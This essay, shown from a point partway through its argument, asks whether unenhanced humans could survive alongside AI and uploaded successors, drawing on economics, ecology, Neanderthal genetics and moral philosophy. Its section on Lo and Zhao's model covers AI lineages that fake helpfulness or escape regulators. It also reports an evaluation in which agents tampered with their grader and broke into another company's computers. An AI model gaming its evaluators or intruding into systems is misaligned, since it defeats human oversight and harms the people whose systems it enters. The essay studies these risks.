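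Restrepo nonetheless expects average wages to be higher than before, while Hanson expected them to collapse. Both tie a worker's pay to the cost of replacing her with a machine, but they disagree about how that cost will change. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's condition that "compute and human skill are the only scarce resources". If nothing else is scarce, the billionth computer is as useful as the first, so a worker who does what would otherwise take a computer keeps her value.

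Scarce land changes the result even if it earns only a small share of income. Let output be *Q*^0.95 × *N*^0.05, where *Q* is all computing power, with human work counted in the same units, and *N* is a fixed stock of natural resources that earns 5% of income. If *Q* grows a millionfold, wages fall by half while rents rise about 500,000-fold. The ratio of rents to wages rises in proportion to *Q*. Once computing power has grown more than tenfold, a worker who used to spend a tenth of her pay on land and energy can no longer afford the same amounts from her wages, and would need to own property to make up the difference.

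### Who owns the machines?

Trammell explains why machines have not already made wages negligible. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as people accumulated hammers, each new one became less valuable and hands became more valuable. Full automation, which he defines as machines being able to make every good or a close substitute for it while capital is plentiful, would end this because robots could use the hammers. Almost all income would then go to the owners of the robots and hammers.

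Few Americans would be among those owners. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% hold no shares at all. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares, while the poorer half own 1%. Housing makes up about half of the wealth that poorer households do have, and Trammell doubts that a cheap house in Kansas City would gain much value from automation. Few people live on rental income now. A reader of the essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* pointed out that 7% of American tax returns include rental income, and thought most of those landlords could not live on it.

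The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. It is now 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell thinks that with full automation the coefficient might settle at around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. In practice, the rich tend to save more and find better investments. People could no longer recover from a financial mistake by earning wages, so a man who gambled away his inheritance would leave his descendants poor for good.

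These figures support Hughes on the facts. The owners Hanson describes do well, but much of the population of one of the richest countries would not be among them. Hanson could reply that he always said people must diversify first.

Even those who did might own the wrong assets. In a reply to Trammell's essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argued that a rapid transition creates new kinds of capital that ordinary funds cannot track, and that AIs will know far better than humans what to buy. He expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero. If poorer investments caused human wealth to multiply by 1.8 a year instead of 1.99, the human share would halve in under seven years. There is already some sign of this problem. Small savers can rarely invest in private firms, which held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

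Growth models of this kind depend heavily on their assumptions. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls their output forecasts "radically assumption-sensitive". Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, also assume that software needs physical equipment to act on the world. Chips and robots then become the bottleneck, and their owners collect the income.

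| Model | What it assumes | Human wages | Who gets most of the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Brain copying comes before human-level AI, and lenders finance copies freely | Fall to about what the cheapest upload accepts | Uploads in total, with much of their pay going to lenders |
| Restrepo | Computing power can do all work, grows without limit and is the only scarce thing besides skill | Stay positive, up to the cost of the computing that would replace the worker | Owners of computing power |
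| Trammell | Machines can make every good or a close substitute, and capital is plentiful | Possibly high, but a tiny share of income | Whoever starts rich and saves most |
| Growiec and colleagues | AI can do all the thinking but needs chips and robots | A vanishing share of income | Owners of chips and robots, who might eventually be AIs |

### Sharing out the capital

Growiec and colleagues compare ways a government could spread this income. How much a basic income reduces inequality depends on who pays for it, and a fixed sum soon becomes trivial in a growing economy. The government could fund it with a tax on capital and let it rise with capital income. Alternatively, it could give everyone an equal stake in the capital itself, which economists call universal basic capital. The government would have to ban the sale of these stakes, because otherwise the poor would sell theirs and the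 old inequality would return. Both schemes could produce the same incomes, but under the tax a few owners would keep the capital and have a motive to hide it and to lobby for a smaller basic income.

Other taxes are less suitable. A "token tax" on the use of AI models would work at first, but it would raise less as software became abundant and income shifted from software to equipment. A tax on land and other resources could raise no more than those resources earn, which is now about 5% of income. Consumption taxes might work well during the transition, but they would fail if AIs used much of the output for purposes other than human consumption.

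A payment that rises with the whole economy would solve Maria's rent problem. If a government taxed all capital income at 40% and divided the money equally among its citizens, someone who owned nothing would get 40% of the average income every year. If resources still earned 5% of all income, she could buy eight times the average person's share of them.

But capital can move, and rapid growth would help it move faster. In Trammell's example, an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and when one raises its taxes, she puts all her new investment into the other. The second country then holds twice as much of her capital as the first after around a decade if returns are 5% a year, or within a year if they are 100%. A lasting tax would therefore need almost all countries to agree, and Trammell fears that a country that refused might soon outgrow the rest combined. Hughes's minimum wage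 for uploads faced the same difficulty.

Growiec and colleagues also consider AIs that control their own earnings. In the resulting "dual economy", the AIs respect human property, and both sides accumulate capital. The human share still shrinks towards nothing, because the AIs' side grows faster. A tax on the AIs would prevent this. If humans received 1% of total output every year, their share could never fall below 1%, however little they saved. But the AIs would then have to keep handing over part of what they own, rather than only leave human possessions alone.

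### Would the successors respect human property?

Hanson thinks unenhanced people could live on their property because robots would need property law for themselves. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares the future to a foreign country where one has to retire. A retiree has few skills to offer there and need not share the inhabitants' values, but she needs them to obey the law. If robots settle disputes with humans under the same law that keeps the peace among robots, he thinks our "retirement income" should buy a comfortable place from which to watch. Robots that let others rob us would weaken the rules that protect their own possessions.

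*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay prompted by Hanson's claim, explains how this might hold even if the robots felt nothing for us. Law is a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. A robot that wanted to plunder humans would have to recruit a majority, measured by power, before anyone reported the plot, and everyone it approached would risk punishment for listening. Recruits might also be robbed later themselves, because once a majority had robbed one minority, it would be easier to assemble another majority to rob a second. Both obstacles depend on power being spread among many robots, since one that was stronger than all the rest together would need no recruits.

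However, successors could keep the law but remove humans from its protection. Hanson notes that newcomers to a democracy might vote to overturn the law under which the natives prosper. When he defended property and contract in another post, *Chalmers Reply #2*, a reader observed that ownership is only a social and political convention. In the 1930s, Germany excluded Jews from that convention, stripping them of their businesses and savings while its courts went on enforcing contracts between other Germans.

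*Might law save us from uncaring AI* argues that robbery is most likely when a society has one obvious dividing line. A would-be robber can then expect others on the same side to join in without any secret planning, and the victims' neighbours can tell themselves that the robbery will stop at the line. The essay therefore recommends a wide variety of robots and human–robot mixtures, trade and friendship between them, and above all a single legal system. Hanson's wish for integration fits this advice. Moravec's settlement goes against it, because only humans would vote and machines would have separate rules.

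A basic income for humans alone would have the same weakness. It would help people with no property, whom Hanson's plan leaves out, but it would put every unenhanced person on a list of beings whom others pay to support. Ordinary shares draw less attention, because a share register need not record what the owner's mind is made of. Universal basic capital might be the best compromise, especially if successors also received stakes, though they would then have to accept limits on copying themselves.

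Salib and Goldstein (2026) would extend the shared system to AIs by giving them the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. In their formal models, humans and AIs under present law would each do best to disable the other permanently, but these rights could make peace more profitable. An AI with savings would lose out if courts stopped protecting savings. But it would also be free to accumulate wealth, which might lead to the dual economy, with its dwindling human share.

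Enhanced people could take what they wanted from unenhanced owners without abolishing property rights. Governments already compel owners to sell land for railways and reservoirs, and pay them the market price. A legislature of enhanced people could take a town's water rights in the same way. The townspeople would receive a very large sum, but whether they could live on it would depend on the price of rights to the remaining rivers.

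## Would competition eliminate the unenhanced?

The price of the remaining rivers would depend on how many successors needed water. Ecologists have a general result that two populations living on the same supplies can coexist only if each limits its own growth more than it limits the other's. Otherwise one population can die out, even if nobody attacks it, because the other has already used the supplies it needed. The biologist Georgii Gause drew this principle, competitive exclusion, from experiments with yeast and single-celled animals in the early 1930s.

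### Two populations on one supply

In the standard model of competition, the Lotka–Volterra equations, each population grows more slowly as the world fills up. The growth rate of the unenhanced population is

*r* × (1 − (*N*₁ + *a*₁₂*N*₂) / *K*₁).

*N*₁ is the number of unenhanced people and *N*₂ the number of successors. *K*₁ is the number of people the world could support without successors, and *r* is how fast people would multiply with unlimited room. The coefficient *a*₁₂ is how much one successor takes of the resources people use, relative to what one person takes. If it is 0.01, a hundred successors take as much as one extra person. The successors have a matching equation, in which *K*₂ is the number of them the world could support without people.

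To see whether the weaker side can last, suppose that the successors have reached their full number, *K*₂, and that hardly any unenhanced people remain. Those few can increase again only if

*K*₁ > *a*₁₂ × *K*₂.

If the world could hold 10 billion humans or 10 trillion successors, the two can coexist only if *a*₁₂ is less than 10 billion divided by 10 trillion, or one thousandth. Each successor must therefore take from the human supply less than a thousandth of what a human needs.

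Even such frugal beings would leave room for people only if they got part of their supplies from something people do not use. If they lived on exactly the same supplies as people, each would use a thousandth as much as a person, and ten trillion of them would use everything. If half of their supplies came from sunlight in space, *a*₁₂ would be 0.0005, and about five billion people could live beside them. If only 1% did, there would be room for a hundred million people.

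The limit also tightens as the number of successors grows. If better technology let the world support a hundred trillion of them, each could take no more than a ten-thousandth of a human's portion. A rule about how much each successor may take would therefore eventually fail unless it also limited their total.

According to a rule from the ecologist David Tilman, when the same resource limits two competitors, the one that can survive on the least of it wins. If uploads were as frugal as Hanson expects, they would win a competition for energy. Two species can coexist more easily if different resources limit them, or if they divide the territory. In Japan, two very similar kinds of charr, a relative of the trout, live mainly at different elevations in the same rivers. If successors ran short of chips or some rare metal before they needed farmland, people might keep the farmland.

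The equations treat every coefficient as fixed and leave out contracts and trade. They allow *a*₁₂ to be negative, which would mean that each successor increased the resources available to humans, perhaps by desalinating seawater. The environment could then support more people with successors than without them. The ecological result therefore shows a danger for populations that compete for the same resources, but it does not establish that successors would compete with humans in this way.

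### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals had lived in Europe and western Asia for almost 400,000 years when modern humans reached northwestern Europe, about 47,000 years ago. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026) report in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* that the Neanderthals had disappeared by about 40,000 years ago. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* places their disappearance between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. The two populations thus overlapped in northwestern Europe for about 7,000 years, though the dates of bone tools from Belgium suggest that they may never have met there.

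Elsewhere, Neanderthals and modern humans interbred, and Neanderthals account for 2–3% of the ancestry of present-day non-Africans, according to *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*. *Reconstructing contact and a potential interbreeding geographical zone* lists three suggested periods of interbreeding, about 250,000–200,000, 120,000–100,000 and 60,000–50,000 years ago. The Neanderthals that Bossoms Mesa and colleagues studied lived between about 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, which overlaps with newer estimates for the last period.

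The genetic traces of this mixing are oddly one-sided. Geneticists have read the genomes of 13 modern humans who lived in Eurasia more than 40,000 years ago, and all 13 had Neanderthal ancestry. Four of them had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back. Yet none of the 16 sequenced Neanderthals from roughly the last ten thousand years before Neanderthals disappeared shows recent modern human ancestry. Perhaps mixed children usually grew up among modern humans, or mixing affected only a few Neanderthal groups whose remains nobody has sampled.

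If the children did go mostly to one side, a small loss in each generation would have been enough. Seven thousand years is about 250 generations. Over that time, a population that otherwise replaces itself but loses 1% of its children to its neighbours in each generation shrinks to 8% of its original size. If it loses 2%, it shrinks to less than 1%. A birth rate 2% below replacement would have the same effect as a 2% loss, and neither would leave much archaeological evidence.

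The cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance remains in dispute. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* sorts the explanations into four groups, which can be combined: the weaknesses of a small population, changes in the environment, competition with modern humans, and interbreeding. It proposes that small groups of modern humans kept arriving and gradually diluted the Neanderthals' genes. The 16 late Neanderthals lacked recent modern human ancestry, which counts against this proposal, at least where they lived.

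Bossoms Mesa and colleagues also tested the idea that Neanderthals died out because harmful mutations had built up. Late Neanderthals did not carry a significantly heavier load of these mutations than early ones by any of three measures, and their genetic diversity had not fallen. The comparison could have missed a modest change because there are so few well-preserved genomes, but it does not support a steady genetic decline.

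The Neanderthals are therefore weak evidence that competition eliminates the less capable side, but better evidence that coexistence can look stable while it is failing. In *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity* (2022), the philosopher Jon Rueda thinks posthumans might not fully replace humans, because large parts of the population would reject the project. He leaves open whether the two would then live in peace, fight or benefit each other. Partial replacement may also be only a stage toward full replacement. For most of those seven thousand years, a Neanderthal would have had no reason to think the arrangement was temporary, whereas the unenhanced would have census data that could show their decline.

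### What competition might select for

Some people would mind replacement less if the replacements had better lives. Rueda examines the principle that humanity has a duty to create posthumans whose existence is "substantially more valuable" than its own. Taken strictly, this principle could require humans to let their own species end. Rueda rejects it, partly because present generations would have to make sacrifices for beings who might never exist, and partly because nobody knows what those beings would value.

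Even someone who accepted the principle could not rely on competition to produce such beings. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues against assuming that evolution will keep moving in good directions because it has done so until now. If life had died out early on 999 of every thousand planets where it began, the survivors on the remaining planets would still see only success in their own past. Such a record is weak evidence that success was likely, and even weaker evidence that it will continue.

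In "The Mindless Outsourcers", one of Bostrom's two scenarios, engineers learn to separate an upload's abilities into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload that has to do its accounts finds it cheaper to rent an arithmetic module than to keep its own skill. Later it rents a module for language, and finally one for deciding what to do with its life. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking are like people who knit their own cardigans: they enjoy it, but they are less productive and are gradually outcompeted. Eventually the economy might contain structures far more intricate than a human brain but no conscious beings. Bostrom's objection is that no one would be there to enjoy the great wealth this economy produced, not that its minds would be made of silicon.

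In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers remain conscious, but their lives are "non-stop high-intensity drudgery". Humour, friendship, art and play have disappeared because they no longer help anyone to multiply.

A small difference in growth rates could quickly leave one population far outnumbered. Suppose that uploads who only work double their numbers every ten days, and that uploads who also play double theirs every eleven. If the two groups start out equal, the workers outnumber the players by ten to one after a year and by a thousand to one after three. But if there were room for them all, the players would also have multiplied about ten-billionfold in the first year. Bostrom therefore distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted. A population can lose its resources and die out, or it can survive, even without shrinking, as a dwindling fraction of the total. He regards the second outcome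 as a disaster too, because the workers would have used up resources that could have supported better lives. Unenhanced people who wanted only to keep their town might find it acceptable.

People often act in ways that do not maximise their number of descendants. Few men, for example, donate to as many sperm banks as they can. Bostrom explains that our desires evolved under different conditions and have not caught up with present ones, partly because human generations are long. Software that could copy itself in minutes would remove that delay.

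Bostrom is sceptical of the hope that play would survive as a form of display, like a peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can grow. Much display serves to attract mates, which a mind that copies itself does not need. An auditor could inspect a mind directly, so the mind would not need display to prove its qualities. Some displays are also worthless in themselves, such as ceremonies at which rival chiefs destroy their own property.

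*Technology will destroy human nature*, a 2012 essay by Kaj Sotala, adds a laboratory example. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. After 74 generations, the strands had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220, because shorter strands copied faster. Sotala expects minds to shed their human traits in the same way once technology removes the constraints that made those traits useful. But the RNA only had to copy itself, while successors in a complicated economy would still have to negotiate, invent and foresee trouble, and nobody knows how much of a human-like mind those tasks require.

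Bostrom has similar doubts about his own scenarios. He suggests that modules might need to fit together so closely that a whole, roughly human-like mind would be the most efficient arrangement. He thinks there is no strong reason either to expect the bad outcome or to rule it out, but argues that if it is the default, only a singleton could prevent it. He also doubts that the ecological result would carry over to a war for resources, because minds, unlike plants, can form alliances. Advanced minds might let others inspect them and commit themselves permanently to one side, so some playful agents would be safe in the winning coalition. Unenhanced people would find it harder to join on such terms, since they would have less to offer and could not open their minds to inspection in the same way.

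The scenarios matter to unenhanced people even though the losers in them are uploads, because several of the arrangements for protecting the unenhanced rely on the successors' goodwill. In Kurzweil's account, for example, the successors' reverence for the past keeps the last biological humans safe. If affection for one's ancestors uses resources and brings no advantage, successors who lack it would multiply faster.

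### Help as insurance

Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because their existence would depend on people. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a model to examine when natural selection would make this true.

Each individual in the model is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power. A lineage consists of the instances that share a heritable way of behaving, such as the copies in one family of models. In every cycle of training and deployment, an instance either spends all its resources on producing more instances or gives up a fraction *c* of those resources to provide a service to people. Lo and Zhao call the second choice "aligned", but they mean only helpful behaviour, whatever the machine's goals. Between 25 and 120 cycles fit into one human generation.

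Helping humanity as a whole gives a lineage no advantage over other lineages, because if its services make people richer and better able to maintain computers, every lineage gains, including those that did nothing. Selection can favour helping only if people specifically reward the lineages that help.

In the model, people choose which instances to restore after a failure, and they mainly choose those that have been helpful. Copies that share software and power supplies can all fail together, and a whole lineage fails this way with probability *p* in each cycle. The table shows the effect when *p* is 5%, helping takes 10% of an instance's resources, and an instance that spends everything on itself doubles in a normal cycle. In this example, people restore every helpful instance and no others, and the machines cannot restore themselves.

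| Share of activity that helps people | Size after a normal cycle | Size after a failure | Long-run growth per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 times | 0 | Dies out at the first failure |
| 10% | 1.98 times | 0.1 times | 71% |
| 50% | 1.9 times | 0.5 times | 78% |
| 100% | 1.8 times | 1 time | 75% |

The lineage that divides its activity equally grows fastest in the long run. Help works like insurance, slowing growth slightly in most cycles but preventing ruin in a few. The machines don't have to understand this, because lineages that help too little or too much become rarer.

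Let *q* be a lineage's own capacity to restore its instances, as a fraction of the human capacity. If people judge perfectly who has helped, selection favours a helpful share of

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × *q*,

or none if the result is negative. With the numbers in the table, the share is 50% when *q* is zero. It falls to 31% when the machines can do a fifth as much restoring as people can, and to nothing when they can do about 53% as much. Human judgement also has to be fairly good. Even if the machines depend entirely on people, selection favours no help unless people treat more than about 74% of instances as they deserve. Tossing a coin would achieve 50%.

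### How much help is enough?

The share of help that is best for a lineage may be too small for people to survive. Lo and Zhao describe human growth per generation as

*g* + Λ × (*f* × *b*₊ − (1 − *f*) × *b*₋).

Here *g* is humans' own growth rate without AI, and *f* is the helpful share of AI activity. The benefit of helpful activity is *b*₊, and the harm of self-directed activity is *b*₋. Λ is the influence of AI on human life, which rises with the number of AI instances per person towards a limit, *L*. Setting growth to zero at that limit gives the share of help that people need:

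f_req = (*b*₋ − *g*/*L*) / (*b*₊ + *b*₋).

Suppose that *b*₊ is 0.03, *b*₋ is 0.02 and *g* is 0.01. If *L* is 1, the required share is (0.02 − 0.01)/0.05, or 0.2. As *L* grows without limit, *g*/*L* approaches 0 and the required share rises toward 0.02/0.05, or 0.4.

| Limit of AI's influence, *L* | Required share of help |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.38 |
| No limit | 0.4 |

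When AI has little influence, humans' own growth makes up for the harm. As that influence increases, human growth matters less and the machines' behaviour decides the outcome. In the example above, a lineage that devotes 31% of its activity to people would let them keep growing if *L* were 1, but would eventually eliminate them if *L* had no limit, because the machines can multiply fast enough without human help.

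This elimination follows from the assumptions alone. Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed activity lowers human population growth, rather than deriving the harm from anything the machines do. If *b*₋ were zero, people would need no help. No one has measured *b*₊ or *b*₋. Elimination can also be very slow. With *L* at 1 and no help, the population in the example shrinks by 1% per generation and takes about 1,900 years to halve.

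Help can persist and still be insufficient, and this point depends less on the details. Selection favors the amount of help that suits the lineage, regardless of how much people need.

### How the bargain could break down

Helping people loses its value as insurance if a machine lineage can secure more restored instances by spending the same resources on its own backups and repair equipment. In the example, helping people uses a tenth of an instance's resources and secures one restored instance, so a full unit of resources secures ten. Lo and Zhao find that the help favored by selection drops straight to zero once a unit spent on self-repair secures more than ten. If a lineage instead gained some ability to restore itself without spending resources, its help would decline only gradually, as in the formula with *q*.

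Growth in the number of instances could have the same effect, even if the machines did not improve and people were no less careful. Suppose that after a failure people can do enough repair work to restore a million instances, and that each instance can do a tenth of the work of restoring itself. With one million instances, selection favours a helpful share of about 40%. With two million, people can do only half as much for each instance, and the share falls to 31%. The share reaches zero at about 5.3 million instances.

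This dilution result requires that the machines can keep multiplying without human help and that effort spent repairing one instance can't be used to repair another. The second requirement is reasonable for replacing burnt-out hardware but not for correcting software, since one patch can fix every copy. Dilution disappears when Lo and Zhao assume software-type repairs in their study of how the two populations affect each other's numbers.

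People could also undermine the bargain. Checking which machines have been helpful takes time and money, but everyone benefits when the machines behave better. In the model, some people check, others restore machines without checking, and children inherit their parents' habit. If the benefits reach everyone equally, the checkers have slightly fewer children, so their habit dies out and the machines stop helping. If checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, the habit can spread, but only if enough people already have it.

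The free-riding problem is real, but the assumption that it works through inheritance and birth rates is not very plausible. Governments tax everyone to pay restaurant inspectors, so inspectors need not have fewer children than anyone else, and people do not take the job because they inherited a taste for it. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the result. A more realistic danger might be that voters cut the inspectors' budget after a long period without accidents.

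Punishment might replace rewards, but it can also fail. Lo and Zhao consider a regulator that restricts the copying of lineages it judges unhelpful and is mistaken 10% of the time. Genuine help reduces a lineage's growth by 10%, faking it by 15%, and escaping the regulator's control by 20%. Genuine help then spreads fastest only if the penalty removes between 12% and 56% of a lineage's growth. Under a lighter penalty, unhelpful lineages grow faster even though they are punished. Under a heavier one, mistaken punishment slows honest lineages so much that faking becomes the better strategy.

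There is already evidence that AI systems try both. In an evaluation at OpenAI in 2026, about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in breaking into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. Good behaviour also might not last once the regulator is gone. If helping reduces a lineage's reproduction by 5% each cycle and brings no reward, then after fifty cycles, or one human generation, the ratio of fully helpful to self-directed lineages falls to about a thirteenth of what it was when control ended.

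### If machines could not recover without people

Total dependence protects people in a different way. Suppose machines cannot repair themselves, and people lose the ability to repair them as the human population becomes small. If self-directed machines cause that population to shrink, each failure destroys more machines because fewer people are there to repair them. If people lost all ability to repair them, the next failure would destroy every machine. As machines become rarer, their influence falls and the human population recovers. Lo and Zhao prove that, under these conditions, the human population cannot dwindle to zero.

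This protection holds even when the machines help people too little. In one simulation, people need 32% of the machines' activity but receive only 20%. The human population shrinks, the machine population collapses, people recover, and the machines begin to multiply again.

The proof requires *L* to be finite, so that the machines can reduce the human population by only a limited percentage in each generation. This leaves time for failures to occur. If each cycle has a 5% chance of failure and a human generation lasts fifty cycles, the chance of at least one failure per generation is 92%. The model contains no event in which machines kill everyone between two failures, so it cannot show that dependence would prevent such an event. It also allows the population to shrink indefinitely without reaching zero. A real population reduced to a few hundred people could die out by accident, and it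 would have lost any security long before then.

When machines depend only partly on people, the outcome can depend on luck. In another set of simulations, the machines can partly restore themselves, and a larger human population can restore more of them. Growth in human numbers then makes help more valuable, which makes the machines more helpful, which lets human numbers grow further. Decline reinforces itself in the same way. Lo and Zhao ran the model a thousand times from the same starting point, changing only when failures occurred. Within ten human generations, people had reached the safe side in 52% of the runs. One of these runs had five failures in the first generation, while a run in which people did not reach the safe side had only one failure, and the machines multiplied before there were enough people to influence them.

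Across a wider range of conditions, the prospects look worse. Lo and Zhao sampled 400,000 combinations of failure rates, costs, human accuracy and required shares, assuming that AI's influence had no limit and that the machines could not restore themselves. Selection favoured enough help in only 2.4% of the combinations. This rose to 99.7% when they made all four ranges more favourable. They chose the ranges for illustration, so neither figure is a real-world probability.

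Payment in ordinary times made a large difference. When people rewarded instances with an extra 20% of their normal output, selection favoured enough help in 36% of the combinations. A lineage does best by being helpful all the time if the reward is large and accurate enough to make up for what it gives up by helping. Something like this already happens when AI companies expand by selling services that people want. This safeguard would weaken if the human share of the world's spending dwindled, as the growth models in the dispute over property suggest it might.

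The model probably overstates how easily a lineage could insure itself. It assumes that copies choose independently, so that some help while others do not, but copies of one program often respond alike. If a whole lineage always acts together, it cannot spread its risk, and selection favours either complete helpfulness or none. With the numbers in the first example, complete helpfulness survives only while the machines' capacity to restore themselves is below about 16% of the human capacity, compared with 53% for a mixture. Lo and Zhao also usually let machines adopt the best behaviour for their situation at once. In three cases where they modelled selection instead, it typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to come close to that behaviour.

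AI systems are still near the dependent end of the scale. People build their data centres, run the power stations and replace broken parts. But an operator whose machines could recover without waiting for engineers would have shorter outages and lower costs, and could take customers from operators who had kept their machines dependent on people.

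## Would the stronger side have reasons to spare the weaker?

The machines in Lo and Zhao's model help people because they need people to repair them. Successors that needed nothing from people might still spare them because they thought it right, or because they would give up very little by doing so. In *Of Justice* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined humans as the stronger side, living among rational creatures so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought people would have a duty of humanity to treat these creatures gently, but no duties of justice toward them. The creatures could own nothing, because "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

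Hume believed that justice exists only because it is useful. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would bother with property, just as nobody claims to own the air. In a shipwreck or a famine, people grab what they need, and few would blame them. Rules of property are useful between these extremes, where goods are limited and people gain by leaving each other's alone. In *Hume on Resentment*, the philosopher Annette Baier points out that the passage on weak creatures adds another condition, a limit on inequality. The two sides must be equal in being able to make each other feel their resentment, so the weaker side can be less clever as long as it can cause the stronger trouble.

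Suppose the software minds downstream of the farming town would gain $5 million by taking its water, but the angry townspeople would then have a 1% chance of wrecking equipment worth $1 billion. The expected damage is $10 million, so the minds are better off keeping the contract. If better locks cut the chance to 0.1%, the expected damage falls to $1 million and the contract is no longer worth keeping. On Hume's account, the town would then have lost its claim to justice, even though its people had not changed.

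Hume's examples were animals, Native Americans and women. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had tempted them to think they were in the position he described, and that they had thrown off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". This is awkward for his theory, since humanity was the only protection he had left to the weak. The example of women is more encouraging. Men everywhere had the strength to keep women without property, but women were usually able to break up the men's alliance and share in the rights of society. They could do this because individual men were attached to them, and Hume's imaginary creatures might have had the same kind of power.

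### Nothing to bargain with

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from self-interest. People who cooperate can produce more than people who work alone, but each is tempted to cheat once the others have done their part. He argued that a person known to keep agreements with others who keep theirs will find more partners, so it is rational to become such a person. Moral rules, for him, are the terms rational bargainers would agree to.

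Suppose the successors could produce 100 alone, the town could produce 10 alone, and together they could produce 130. Neither side will accept less than it could get without the other, so the successors can hope for at most 120 and the town for at most 30. Gauthier measures a side's concession as the fraction of its hoped-for gain that it gives up, and he recommends the bargain that keeps the largest such fraction as small as possible. Here the successors would get 110 and the town 20, and each side would give up half of its hoped-for gain.

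If the successors then build machines that do the town's part of the work, the joint total falls to 110, which is what the two sides could produce separately, so they have nothing left to bargain over. In 2013 Gauthier revised his theory to measure each side's actual gain from cooperation as a fraction of its greatest possible gain. Both gains would now be zero for the town, so the fraction would be undefined.

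Gauthier did include a rule against robbery, the "Lockean proviso" he adapted from John Locke, which forbids bettering oneself by making others worse off. But its purpose is to give the bargainers a starting point from which they could trust each other to keep the agreement, and successors that had no use for an agreement wouldn't need that trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains that the parties to such a contract must be able to contribute something or at least threaten to disrupt the arrangement. Critics object that this requirement leaves out severely disabled people, the global poor and animals.

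Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, such as Thomas Scanlon, reject this approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they ground morality in the equal moral status that persons have because of their capacity for rational agency. The townspeople have that capacity whether or not anyone can profit from them. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) add that weighting interests by bargaining power comes "perilously close" to might makes right. They also argue that it gives no guidance to a powerful being that already cares about the weak and wants to know how to share with them.

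### Could anyone outrank a person?

A being's moral status is how much its interests count in their own right and what others may not do to it. Most people think a person has higher moral status than a mouse. If the difference comes from the person's greater mental abilities, beings with far greater mental abilities than ours might be "post-persons", with higher moral status than ordinary people.

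Nicholas Agar, whose warning about an enhanced overclass Hughes disputed, argues in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than persons, are possible. Nobody can describe the ability that would give them this status, but Agar expects this because beings that lack the abilities for a status cannot say what those abilities are. A mouse, for example, cannot describe what makes a person special. His evidence for a higher status is that people already sacrifice rocks for the sake of animals, and animals for the sake of persons. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if the people who made this ranking also had the highest possible status.

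Post-persons might then be morally permitted to use people as people use animals. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, gives medical testing and the order of rescue after a disaster as examples. Agar concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating post-persons, because their needs would outweigh those of existing people and nobody wrongs them by not creating them. Brennan hopes to avoid the danger by having each generation enhanced only moderately, starting before birth or in infancy, until the whole population has become far more capable together. But anyone who declined enhancement would still end up living beside beings with far greater abilities.

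The philosopher Allen Buchanan replies that personhood is a threshold. On his view, people deserve respect because they can be accountable for reasons, meaning they can give reasons for their actions, judge other people's reasons and act accordingly. A being either has this capacity or lacks it, and everyone who has it has the same status. Someone who reasoned much better than we do might deserve more admiration, as a saint does, but like the saint would have no more right than anyone else to experiment on other people.

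Jeff McMahan has pointed out a difficulty for both sides. If people rank above animals because of their mental abilities, it is hard to explain why a similar gap above people should make no difference. Buchanan's threshold suits the beings who chose it. A post-person could accept a threshold but place it at an ability that people lack, and would probably find that version just as convincing. On Agar's ladder, where status rises with ability, some people with severe cognitive disabilities would rank below others, which few defenders of human rights would accept. Newborn babies are also a problem for Buchanan, because they cannot yet account for their actions.

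One defense of the threshold holds that persons are inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice them for others' benefit, and that no being can be more than inviolable. But few people believe this protection is absolute. Someone who would never kill one innocent person to save five might do so to save a million. A post-person could therefore have stronger protection than we do, if it were wrong to kill one even to save a billion people.

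The philosopher David DeGrazia suggests giving up ranks of moral status and considering equal interests equally. A broken leg would then matter as much in a person as in a post-person, if it hurt as much. This protects people from being outranked, but it also gives animals a much stronger claim on people than most now accept. People could still be outweighed by beings that get more wellbeing from the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom call such a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is extraordinarily good at turning resources into wellbeing, and distinguish it from a "super-patient", which has more than human moral status. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, the human uses 120 times as much as each of them. A successor that counted everyone equally and wanted to do the most good would give the energy to the digital minds.

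Rueda reports that the philosopher Julian Savulescu has drawn a similar conclusion about posthumans. Savulescu wrote that if posthumans had longer and better lives, that could justify saving or creating them instead of having more human descendants. A threshold like Buchanan's would forbid killing the townspeople to make room, but it would not settle how large a share of the river they deserved. The size of that share could matter as much to the unenhanced as the ban on killing, since a population can die out because others have fair-sounding claims to everything it lives on.

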